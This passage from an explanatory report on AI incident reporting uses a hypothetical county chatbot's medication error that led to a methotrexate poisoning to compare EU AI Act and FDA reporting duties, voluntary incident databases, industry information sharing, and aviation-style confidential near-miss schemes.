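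These duties won't have much effect yet. The reporting article has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the final guidance on serious incidents, due in August 2025, had still not been published in summer 2026.

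The AI Act will also bind deployers. A hospital that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system will have to inform the provider and the authorities. A European version of the county's chatbot might fall outside these rules, because a service that only answers general questions about medicines may not count as high-risk.

In the United States, medical device rules are the most likely to apply. Manufacturers must generally report a death or serious injury to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if their device may have caused or contributed to it. They must also report malfunctions that could cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules apply only if the chatbot is legally a device, which depends largely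 on whether it gives advice about a particular patient or only general information. The county gets a written legal opinion before launch because, if the chatbot is a device, the county or its software firm could be the manufacturer.

If the chatbot isn't a device, perhaps nobody has to report the man's methotrexate poisoning to any safety regulator. The county partly fills this gap by informing its suppliers within a day and publishing a short account of every serious incident, without the patient's details.

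### Incident databases and confidential reports

The county can also send its account to a voluntary database, such as the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and editors filter them before publishing them for anyone to read. Deployers can use the entries to check their own lists, but Wei and Heim report that the entries often lack the detail needed to prevent a repeat. For example, an entry based on a news story can describe the man's illness without mentioning the merged leaflet.

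AI companies have a separate channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the agreement is limited to risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons, so it probably does not cover a methotrexate error.

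Aviation has a better way to collect reports of near misses. Pilots and other staff can send them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. Fear of punishment matters in medicine too. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

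Copying the system doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme for US railways, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Confidential reports also do little to hold a company responsible for an injury, while mandatory reports can change what companies do. In one study, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

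A scheme for deployers could therefore start small. The county and its neighbour agree that a pharmacist in each will collect the other's near-miss reports, remove the names and send both teams the lessons every quarter. Staff who report their own mistakes face no discipline unless they meant to cause harm. Before anyone promises confidentiality, the county's lawyer checks whether a records request or a lawsuit could force disclosure of the reports.
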